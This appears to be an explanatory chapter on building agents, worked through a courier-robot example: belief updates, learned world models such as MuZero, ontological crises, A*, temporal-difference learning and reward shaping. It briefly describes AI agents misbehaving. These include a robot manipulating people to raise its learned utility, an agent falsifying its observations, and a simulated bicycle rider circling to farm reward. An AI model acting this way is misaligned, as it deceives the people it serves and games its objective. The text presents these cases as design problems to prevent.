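An agent that learns its utility function from people may be able to raise its score by manipulating them. For example, a courier robot that infers its function from recipients' complaints could persuade them that dents don't matter. Hibbard argues that a designer can prevent this by having the function evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the function scores tomorrow's deliveries by the standards of today's recipients, the robot can still improve its estimate of what those recipients want, but it gains nothing by changing their minds.

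## Building the perception that the utility function relies on

The courier robot's owner has decided what the utility function should score, and perception now has to supply the belief state that the robot applies the function to. A designer can list the possible states of the world and have the robot compute a probability for each, or train a neural network to produce a summary whose contents the designer doesn't specify.

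### Computing the belief state

If the designer lists the states, the robot can keep its belief up to date by applying Bayes' rule at every time step. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability it assigns to state *s*. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum uses the world model to predict the state of the world after the action. The factor *P*(*o* | *s*′) then raises the probability of the states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model is correct, the robot can discard the observation, because the new belief contains all the information the observation gave about the present state.

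Until now the robot has assumed that half of all floors are wet. Suppose the owner checks the cleaning records and finds that only 20% are. Out of 100 deliveries, the 20 wet floors produce 18 "wet" readings and 2 "dry" ones, while the 80 dry floors produce 8 "wet" readings and 72 "dry" ones. After a "wet" reading, the probability of a wet floor is 18/26, or 0.69. After a "dry" reading, it is 2/74, or 0.03.

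| Sensor reading | Probability that the floor is wet | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.03 | 9.6 | 8 |
| Wet | 0.69 | −0.4 | 8 |

The robot makes the same choices as before, but it would not in every building. If only 1% of floors were wet, a "wet" reading would raise the probability to only 8%, and the short corridor would still be the better choice, at 8.75 against 8 for the long way. A robot that still assumed 50% would take the long way after every false alarm.

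Several readings are easier to combine as odds. The odds of a wet floor start at 1 to 4, and each "wet" reading multiplies them by 9, so two such readings give 81 to 4, or 95%. This multiplication is valid only if the sensor's errors are independent. If a smear on the lens caused the first false reading, it will probably cause the second, and the robot will become more confident without any new information.

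The prediction step matters when the world changes between readings. Suppose that over half an hour a wet floor has a 50% chance of drying and a dry one has a 5% chance of getting wet. A robot that was 69% sure the floor was wet should be only 36% sure half an hour later, even without a new reading.

Actions can also make an ambiguous observation informative. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, but it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Suppose it has no idea where it is and sees neither end. It must be in one of the two middle locations, with probability ½ each. If it moves right and again sees neither end, it must now be in the third location, because moving right from the third would have taken it to the right end.

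This method needs much more memory and computation as the number of states grows. A building with 40 corridors, each wet or dry, has about 1.1 trillion possible states. The robot could store 40 separate probabilities instead, but it would overlook that cleaners usually mop a whole storey at once, so if one corridor is wet, its neighbours are more likely to be wet too.

### Learning a summary instead

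A recurrent neural network avoids the list of states. It updates a set of numbers *h* recursively at each step:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Training adjusts the parameters θ until the summary *h* is useful for some task. Sutton calls any such summary a "subjective state" because it need not correspond to how the world works. In another family of methods, the summary is a set of predictions about future observations.

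The designer no longer has to supply the probabilities in Bayes' rule, but no number in *h* is labelled "wet" or "damaged". A utility function that scores damaged parcels needs a decoder, such as a small classifier that estimates the probability of damage from *h*. The decoder works only if the network has kept the relevant information in *h*, which depends mostly on how the designer trained the network.

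One option is to train the network to predict its next observation. The summary then has to keep whatever affects what the robot will see, including the pattern of the carpet and the faces of people walking past. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that predicting images accurately takes large networks and careful design, and that much of this effort goes into details irrelevant to the task.

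The other option is to train the network to predict only rewards and the quantities that planning needs. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known example. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three networks:

1. The representation network turns past observations into a hidden state.
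2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a reward.
3. The prediction network estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests which actions to consider.

Training runs the model five steps forward along a recorded game and compares its predicted rewards with the real ones, its predicted values with the later results, and its suggested actions with the ones that search preferred. Training does not require the hidden state to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games.

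### What a value-equivalent model leaves out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely what a model of this kind has to get right. Planning repeatedly computes the quantity

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right],$$

which is the immediate reward plus the value *v* of the next state. Policy π chooses the action *A*, the model supplies the reward and the next state *S*′, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if they give the same result for every combination of the two. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model.

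A value-equivalent model may be false in other respects. The accurate model of a wet short corridor predicts that half the parcels arrive on time and half arrive damaged. A different model predicts that no parcels arrive on time, 54% are late and 46% are damaged. Both give the corridor a value of −5, so the robot would make the same choices with either one. Now suppose the owner starts sending urgent medicine and raises the value of an on-time delivery from 10 to 40:

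| Model of the wet short corridor | On time | Late | Damaged | Value if on time is worth 10 | Value if on time is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 0% | 50% | −5 | 10 |
| Value equivalent | 0% | 54% | 46% | −5 | −5 |

The long corridor is still worth 8, so the robot should now risk the short one. But with the value-equivalent model it would take the long corridor, because that model predicts no on-time deliveries to which the new number could apply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such models as misspecified in a way that suits the task. They give the right values even where they wrongly predict what the agent will observe.

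Grimm and colleagues show that the set of acceptable models shrinks as a designer adds policies and functions, until only the perfect model is left. In the courier's case two functions are enough, because a model that gives the right value both when an on-time delivery is worth 10 and when it is worth 40 must have probabilities of 50%, 0% and 50%. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set adds no constraint, so a model with the right probability for each of the three outcomes gives the right value whatever numbers the owner assigns to them. A designer who expects the numbers to change should therefore train the model to predict outcomes as well as values.

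That precaution does not help if the categories change. Suppose perception produces the same summary for a soaked parcel and a crushed one, since both score −20. The owner later realises that most soaked parcels contain clothes, which dry out, and wants to raise the score for soaked parcels to 6. Any utility function computed from that summary must give both parcels the same score, so the owner would have to retrain perception. This is much easier if the robot has stored its original camera images, since the difference may still be visible there.

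Value equivalence has an advantage when the goal is fixed and the network is small. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting a limited model to observed transitions can produce one that gets values wrong, even when another model of the same kind would get them exactly right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) considers models that only have to predict the true value of each policy. Many models meet this condition, and all of them are sufficient for finding the best policy, though they may ignore much of the environment. MuZero can discard information this way because the definition of winning at Go will not change, but a courier's owner has less reason to assume that the goal will stay the same.

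### When the old concepts disappear

Retraining perception can also remove concepts that the utility function needs. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things its model contains. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, it may have nothing to apply that definition to.

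An agent could avoid the crisis by scoring its observations, because their format stays the same, but it would then have a reason to falsify them, as with the delusion box. It could instead keep its original concepts forever and explain everything in terms of them. The utility function would then always apply, but the agent would predict badly if those concepts did not fit the world.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the utility function from the old model to the new one. His method requires both models to have a finite number of hidden states and to share the same actions and observations.

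1. **Write both models as tables.** For each action *x*, the matrix *T*ˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The matrix *A* holds the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has subscript 0 and the new one subscript 1.
2. **Set up translations in both directions.** The function φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A second function, φ⁻¹, goes from old to new, though it need not be an exact inverse.
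3. **Adjust the translations until each model can simulate the other.** Translating a new state into old terms, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the new model. The predicted observations should match as well.
4. **Score each new state** by the expected old utility of its translation, *U*(φ(*s*)).

The third step amounts to minimising

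$$\sum_x \left[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1})\right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}),$$

where *D* adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. (The formula printed in his paper has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which fits neither his description nor the sizes of the matrices.)

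He tested the method on the corridor. The agent wants to stand at the right end of what it believes are four locations, and then finds out that there are five. A program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. In the best of 10 runs, it matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second location with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle location about evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

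This goal was easy to translate because both models have a right end that the agent can see. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third location from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the fourth location and about 0.5 to the third. That makes sense if the designer meant "next to the right end", but it is wrong if they meant "three steps along". Both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor, so we can't tell from the old utility function which one the designer meant.

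De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The program also found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so an agent might settle on a poor translation. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous.

A more practical safeguard for the courier is to keep a collection of parcels that people have labelled as intact or damaged. After each change to perception, the owner can train a new damage classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. This works for concepts that people can recognise in examples, but it doesn't show what the robot should do about cases the old concept never covered.

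### Values that refer to hidden variables

The same difficulty arises when one agent is supposed to pursue another's goals. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a person's values as a function of latent variables. These are things in the person's model of the world that nobody observes directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. He asks which variables in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to these latent variables.

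The courier robot's owner wants parcels to arrive intact, meaning with their contents unharmed, but the robot sees only the outside of the box. If its model has no variable for the contents, its closest match for "intact" is an undented box, which might contain a broken vase. Hibbard's model-based utility function depends on matching human concepts to variables in the model, and Wentworth asks what would make such a match correct.

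People want their values to actually be satisfied, even where they will never find out. An AI that asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds could learn to favour worlds whose disasters do not appear in the pictures. Ranking the AI's possible actions instead would help only if the person could predict their effects. Observing people's choices is also insufficient, because those choices depend on people's estimates of the world and reveal little about what they value among things they cannot affect.

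But some latent variables correspond to nothing real. Wentworth gives the example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model won't contain any ghosts whose happiness the AI could increase. He is more optimistic about concepts like "tree", which refer to a pattern that even an alien could discover, since examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

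An advanced AI would probably understand what people mean by "intact", but the designer would still have to make the AI's goal match that understanding. There is also not always a neutral translation. People sometimes discover that something they valued does not exist, and they have views about what to care about instead. A good translation would have to take those views into account, and comparing the structure of two models would not reveal them.

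### Whether better models lead to better decisions

A designer with a limited budget needs to know how much a better model will improve the agent's choices. In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model did as well as search with a perfect model, even when it had 10 seconds per move after training with about 0.1 seconds per move. In Atari games, though, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulated sequences per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate for Atari.

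Jinke He and colleagues tested MuZero's learned models by comparing the rewards they predicted with the rewards that the real environments gave. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control problems and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies reliably, and the error grew as the policy departed from the behaviour that had produced the training data. Even so, the agents performed much better with search than without it. One reason is that MuZero's fast policy directs the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. The learned value function may also account for part of the gain. A model can therefore support good decisions while being unreliable about unfamiliar ones, which is where an agent would most need it to find a new strategy.

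*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 language models as world models in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building civilisations. It measures their ability to forecast how a game would continue, infer hidden facts such as a rival's aggressiveness, and predict what would change if someone altered the game. For the third task, the researchers ran altered and unaltered copies of a saved game and compared the results.

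GLM-5.3 made the best numerical forecasts but did no better than chance at ranking rivals by their hidden traits. Most models predicted the direction of a change better than chance, but in the main setting all 11 estimated its size less accurately than a rule that always predicts no change. The models also revised their forecasts about as much after trivial alterations as after real ones.

The researchers then gave advice from some of these models to a fixed player, the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which played 150 turns in each of 76 worlds. Its average final score was 157.5 without advice, 164.0 with advice from a second copy of itself, and 160.8 with advice from Kimi K3. Both gains are small compared with the variation between worlds, and their 95% confidence intervals include zero.

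A shorter experiment compared four advisers at single decision points in 36 worlds. The player revised its plan after receiving advice, and the researchers ran each revised plan four times for 20 turns. They compared the results with those of a plan the player had revised without advice. The percentages below show each adviser's score on each ability, where 0% is a fixed baseline and 100% is the estimated best achievable score.

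| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain in game score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 (−1.38 to 1.69) |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 (−2.70 to 1.33) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 (−0.26 to 3.00) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 (−0.47 to 3.11) |

The best forecaster, Kimi K3, gave the least useful advice, while the two advisers that were best at inferring hidden facts gave the most useful. This fits the idea that an agent needs good perception and a good model of consequences more than it needs to extrapolate trends. But four advisers are too few to establish the pattern, and none produced a clear gain on its own. The 1.94-point difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is better supported, with an interval of 0.55 to 3.54.

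In one game, the player had decided to abandon two cities because it gave them a 100% chance of falling. Opus 5 pointed out that this was the chance of losing them if an enemy attacked, and that an attack was far from certain. The player moved a defender and bought another, and finished with an average of 124 points instead of 102. Yet Opus 5's own forecast for the original plan had been much too optimistic, with a middle estimate of 155. It had corrected a mistake in the player's beliefs without predicting the score well. (The researchers picked this case afterwards because the advice had worked. In another game, they describe how Sol's advice to build extra defences cost the player 8 points and saved no cities.)

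An agent that plans by search also has to use its model's forecasts to choose among plans. The researchers tested this by pooling the original plan, the player's own revision and the four plans based on advice. When they chose the best plan using trial runs in the actual game and then tested it in further runs, choosing from all six plans added 2.36 points over choosing from only the first two. When they chose using the advisers' forecasts alone, none of the four produced a gain they could distinguish from zero.

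## Building heuristics that rank options

Even with good beliefs and a good world model, the courier robot has more options than it can examine, so it needs a way to rank them that takes little computation. Designers first wrote these rankings by hand and later let agents learn them from experience.

### Scoring chess positions by hand

Chess programs needed rankings early, because a typical position offers about 30 legal moves. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated that a machine examining a million lines of play per second would need more than 10^90 years to work out its first move. (Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, also founded information theory.) Some games have an exact shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation with the size of each pile reveals who can force a win, so a program can play perfectly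 by looking one move ahead. Shannon expected that nobody would find a simple function of this kind for chess, and he proposed an approximate one:

$$\begin{aligned} f(P) = {} & 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P \\ & - 0.5(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M \end{aligned}$$

Each Δ stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* stand for three weaknesses, doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and *M* stands for legal moves. The king has a weight of 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else.

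The table applies the formula to a position from a standard opening (1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bb5 a6 4 Bxc6 dxc6 5 O-O f6).

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Queens | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rooks | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pawns | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubled pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Backward and isolated pawns | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
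| Legal moves | 23 | 33 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | −0.5 |

The formula puts Black ahead by half a pawn, because its freedom of movement outweighs its doubled pawn. But Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and if each legal move counted for 0.05 instead of 0.1, the position would be level.

The simplest program tries each legal move, scores the resulting position and picks the move with the highest score. In this position it would blunder by capturing the pawn on e5 with White's knight, which raises the score to 1.4 but lets Black's pawn capture the knight. Shannon therefore restricted the formula to quiet positions, where no exchange is in progress. The program should follow captures to their end before applying the formula.

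### Estimating the remaining distance

For path-finding, a designer can often take the ranking from a map. The algorithm A\*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, gives each place *n* the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where *g* is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h* estimates the distance from *n* to the goal. Here *f* is a cost, so lower is better. The algorithm works as follows:

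1. Put the start on a list of places to examine.
2. Take the place with the lowest *f* off the list. If it is the goal, stop and return the route.
3. Otherwise, compute *g* and *f* for each neighbouring place. Put the neighbour on the list if the program has not reached it before, or if the new route to it is shorter.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the courier has to get from the mail room to an office. It can go 40 metres to the atrium and then 80 metres to the office. Or it can go 30 metres to the lift lobby, 30 to the copy room and 40 to the office. The estimate *h* is the straight-line distance on the floor plan.

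| Place | *g* | *h* | *g* + *h* | *g* + 2*h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrium | 40 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Lift lobby | 30 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Copy room | 60 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Office, through the atrium | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Office, through the copy room | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

After the mail room, the program examines the atrium, which has the lowest score. The atrium is close to the office, but a wall is in the way, so the program adds the office to the list at 120. The lift lobby, at 90, now has the lowest score, followed by the copy room at 100. From there the program finds the office at 100 and returns the shorter route.

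A\* always finds a shortest route if *h* is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining distance. To see why, suppose the program is about to accept a longer route. Some place on the shortest route must still be on the list, with its correct *g*. Since its *h* is at most the true remaining distance, its score *f* is at most the length of the shortest route. This is lower than the score of the longer route, so the program would have examined that place first. This argument fails if *h* overestimates the distance. If *h* for the lift lobby were 100 instead of 60, the lobby's score would be 130, and the program would accept the 120-metre route without examining the lobby.

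Straight-line distance is admissible because it is the exact length of the best route if the robot can drive through walls. Removing walls can shorten the best route but never lengthen it. Designers can find admissible estimates for many other problems by dropping a restriction and solving the easier problem exactly. An *h* of zero everywhere is also admissible, but it doesn't help the program choose a direction.

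Weighted A\* multiplies *h* by a number *w* greater than 1, which makes the program favour places that look close to the goal. With *w* = 2, it examines the mail room and the atrium and then accepts the office at 120, because the lift lobby scores 150. It has examined two places instead of four and found a route 20% longer than the best. (With an admissible *h*, the route is never more than *w* times as long as the best one.)

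### Learning values from experience

No floor plan shows how much it is worth to be halfway down a corridor with a fragile parcel. The robot can learn such values by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one. When the robot moves from state *S* to state *S*′ and receives reward *R*, it makes the update

$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)\right].$$

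The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the old estimate and the one made one step later with more information.

Suppose the robot's value estimate is 6 for the entrance of the short corridor and 9 for the midpoint with the parcel intact. The robot drives to the midpoint and receives no reward. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the error is 0 + 9 − 6 = 3, so the estimate for the entrance rises to 6.3. The robot then delivers the parcel on time for a reward of 10, and the estimate for the midpoint rises from 9 to 9.1. The first update took place before the outcome of the delivery was known.

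The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits until the trip is over and moves every estimate towards the actual result. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two on a batch of eight short episodes. One goes from state A to state B and earns nothing. The other seven begin in B, and six of them earn a reward of 1. Both methods value B at 0.75, since six of the eight visits earned 1. But the Monte Carlo method values A at 0, because the only episode from A earned nothing, while temporal-difference learning values it at 0.75, because A led to B.

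The Monte Carlo answer fits the past episodes perfectly, but Sutton and Barto expect the other answer to predict new ones better, provided that the future depends only on the present state. For that condition to hold, the robot's summary of what it perceives must keep any fact that affects the future. If A means "carrying glass" and the summary drops this fact on the way to B, the value of 0.75 may be far too high.

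Temporal-difference learning converges to the correct values for a fixed policy if the robot stores its estimates in a table and uses suitable step sizes. A learned value is therefore an estimate of the results the agent will get if it keeps behaving as it does now. If the robot always races through the short corridor, the value of the entrance reflects the damage that racing causes, so a robot that drives carefully should not rely on it.

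Learning from real trips alone can be slow, because information about a reward moves back only one step at a time. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton ran a learner in a maze with a reward only at the goal. After one trip, it had learned only the last step. When it also learned a world model and practised on 100 imagined steps for every real one, it generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

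LeCun's design also needs a learned estimate, the critic, which predicts the fixed intrinsic cost. Meta AI left open how exactly to train it, but LeCun (2022) gives a simple method in the position paper that followed:

1. While the agent plans, a short-term memory stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost of that state.
2. For training, the critic retrieves a past state together with the intrinsic cost recorded some interval later.
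3. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction from the earlier state and the later cost.

If the courier's memory holds a picture of a wet corridor followed a minute later by the cost of a broken vase, the critic learns to predict a high cost from the picture. With an interval of one minute, though, it would miss damage that the recipient discovers after an hour. LeCun suggests that the critic could instead predict a discounted sum of future costs, which would make it a value function in the usual sense. The memory can also store imaginary states generated by the world model, since the intrinsic cost can score those too.

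In the position paper, the configurator prepares the other modules for each task and sets the weight of each term in the intrinsic cost. If it gave "damage to parcels" a weight of zero, that term would have no effect even though nobody had altered it, so the weights need as much protection as the terms.

### Learning which options to examine

An agent that ranks actions with a value function first has to predict where each action leads. A learned policy skips this step by ranking the actions directly. Shannon sketched a hand-written function that does this for chess, scoring each move by how much it is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks get high scores, defensive moves get medium scores, and most other moves get low ones. The score a move needs in order to be explored rises as the program looks further ahead. Shannon warned that the function must not discard moves that merely look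 bad, since leaving a piece open to capture is often a strong move. Human experts are also selective, and in one experiment he cites, a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's predecessor to MuZero, learned to rank moves by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. The probabilities guide the search towards promising moves, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the search results.

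Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search simulates 800 lines of play and finds that the second move keeps leading to better positions, so it spends 200 lines on the first move, 550 on the second and 50 on the third. Training then pushes the three probabilities towards 25%, 69% and 6%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with the second move. Because the ranking is graded, the search still explores low-probability moves, whereas a strict cut-off would exclude them permanently.

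LeCun's agent would learn its policy in much the same way. It plans a sequence of actions, and training adjusts the policy until the actions it proposes without planning resemble the planned ones. The agent can then act on those proposals directly or use them as the starting point for further planning. The policy also learns any errors in the plans it was trained on. If the world model predicted that wet floors are harmless, the policy will favour wet corridors until the agent trains it on new plans, even if someone corrects the model before then.

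### What a ranking has to get right

If an agent always takes the top-ranked option, the heuristic only has to rank the best option first. With 30 options, the order of the other 29 doesn't affect the choice. The requirement is even weaker if the heuristic just picks three options for search to examine, since the best option then only has to be among those three.

Shannon's program also uses only the order of the scores, even when it looks several moves ahead, because it assumes that White picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. Cubing every score would preserve their order, so the program would play the same moves.

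The sizes of the scores, and not just their order, matter once the agent combines them with probabilities, as with the utility function. Suppose the courier's heuristic scores an on-time delivery 3, a late one 2 and a damaged parcel 1, which is the right order. After a "wet" reading in the original building, the short corridor has a 45% chance of damaging the parcel, so it scores 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.1, and the long one scores 2. The agent wrongly chooses the short corridor because the heuristic scores a late delivery halfway between the other two outcomes, when a late delivery is nearly as good as an on-time one.

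Adding scores to other quantities has the same effect. In the A\* example, doubling *h* didn't change which places looked closest to the office, but it changed the route because the program adds *h* to the distance already travelled. A designer who trains a heuristic only on comparisons, such as "this outcome is better than that one", can use it to draw up a shortlist but shouldn't average its scores. A policy's probabilities aren't utilities either. In AlphaZero, a 60% probability for a move guides how much the search explores the move and doesn't measure how much better it is.

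### Where the courier's heuristic comes from

Nobody has to program the courier to prefer the short corridor. Suppose it trains in a dry building where only 2% of floors are wet. The short corridor is worth 10 on a dry floor and −5 on a wet one, so a robot that always takes it averages

$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times (-5) = 9.7,$$

against 8 for the long corridor. Training that strengthens whatever earns more reward will produce the rule "prefer the short corridor".

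The robot could do slightly better by using its sensor. Most "wet" readings in this building are false alarms, so the floor is actually wet after only about 16% of them. After a "wet" reading, the short corridor is worth 7.7, slightly less than the long corridor's 8. These readings come up on about 12% of deliveries, so taking the long corridor after each one raises the robot's average from 9.70 to 9.74.

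The difference is so small relative to chance variation that the robot would need about 20,000 deliveries before the advantage of heeding the sensor was twice its standard error, even if it tried both corridors after every "wet" reading. A robot that has settled on the short corridor would need longer because it rarely tries the other one. A designer who wanted a small, fast policy might even leave the sensor out on purpose.

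The heuristic therefore works well in the building where the robot learned it, but it averages only 2.5 in the original building, where half the floors are wet.

Further experience may correct the rule, depending on how the agent learns. In the paper with the maze experiment, Sutton let three learners find a short path to the goal, blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. One learner, which stored a policy separately from its value for each state, earned almost no reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. The other two, which stored a value for each action in each state, found the detour after about 800 steps.

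In a second test, Sutton left the long path open and added a shortcut. The only learner to find it was the one that received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried recently. The long path still worked, so nothing prompted the other two to explore. The bonus made the learner that received it earn slightly less while the maze stayed the same.

### Giving hints without changing the goal

A robot rewarded only on delivery may wander for a long time before its first success. The owner can speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, but poorly chosen ones change the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving closer, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

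Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. Their theorem states that this never changes which policies are optimal. Conversely, no other form of added reward that depends on the transition is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward.

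The proof rests on a cancellation. Over a path of *T* steps, the discounted additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between is added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. The designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode can end, so the first term on the right disappears. If the episode never ends, that term approaches zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same addition from that state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

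The A\* estimate can supply the courier's potential Φ, which is minus the straight-line distance to the office in tens of metres. Φ is −7 in the mail room, −6 in the lift lobby, −4 in the copy room, −3 in the atrium and 0 in the office. With γ set to 1, the robot receives additions of 1, 2 and 4 on the route through the lift lobby, and 4 and 3 on the route through the atrium. Both routes total 7, so the additions give neither an advantage. If the robot turns back from the lobby to the mail room, it loses the 1 it had gained.

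Rewarding the robot with Φ(*s*′) without subtracting Φ(*s*) would make the estimate part of its goal. Even a one-time bonus can change the robot's choice. Suppose the owner of the robot in the dry building gives it 1 point for reaching the midpoint of the short corridor. After a "wet" reading, that corridor is worth 8.7 instead of 7.7, and the robot takes it when it should take the long one. With a potential of 1 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere, the robot would gain the point there and lose it on leaving.

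Some designers now have language models write the additional rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards do not follow the potential-based form and so lack its guarantee. It adds that a bonus given at every step can favour longer trips.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that loops can still earn hints under the theorem. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is −10 everywhere except at the end of the task, where it is 0. A robot that stands still then receives a hint of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. If it stands still forever, its discounted total is 10, which it could also get at once by finishing the task, so waiting never increases the total.

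A guarantee about optimal policies also does little to ensure that the agent learns quickly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering the agent away from useful states. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. When the agent is halfway there, a step forward earns a hint of at most 0.12, but a step into lava earns 0.5, because the episode ends and the potential jumps to zero. The discounted hints add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes. Until the agent finds that reward, it could easily learn to prefer the lava.

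Raising the potential by 1 everywhere except at the ends would turn the hint for the lava into a penalty of 0.5. But it would also put a penalty of about 0.88 on the final step into the goal, so the designer has to choose which early mistake is easier for the agent to unlearn.

Later researchers extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. Attempts to convert any kind of advice into a potential have been less reliable. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers showed one such conversion can alter the optimal policy and proposed shrinking the hints to zero by the end of training.

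The owner can also give the same hints without changing the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with the potential built into its estimates of each action's value. The courier's owner can therefore enter the straight-line distances as the robot's first guesses and let experience correct them.

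## Deciding when to rely on heuristics and when to calculate

The courier robot now has beliefs, a world model, a utility function and a heuristic ranking of its options. At every step it has to either act on the ranking or spend time checking it. One program can do both:

```
repeat:
    belief  = perceive(belief, last_action, observation)
    ranking = fast_policy(belief)
    choice  = top of ranking
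    results = empty
    while another search step is worth its cost:
        path = select(ranking, results)
        end  = world_model(belief, path)
        if end is a final outcome:
            score = utility(end)
        else:
            score = value_estimate(end)
        add score to results for each action on path
        choice = best option according to results
    act(choice)
    last_action = choice
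```

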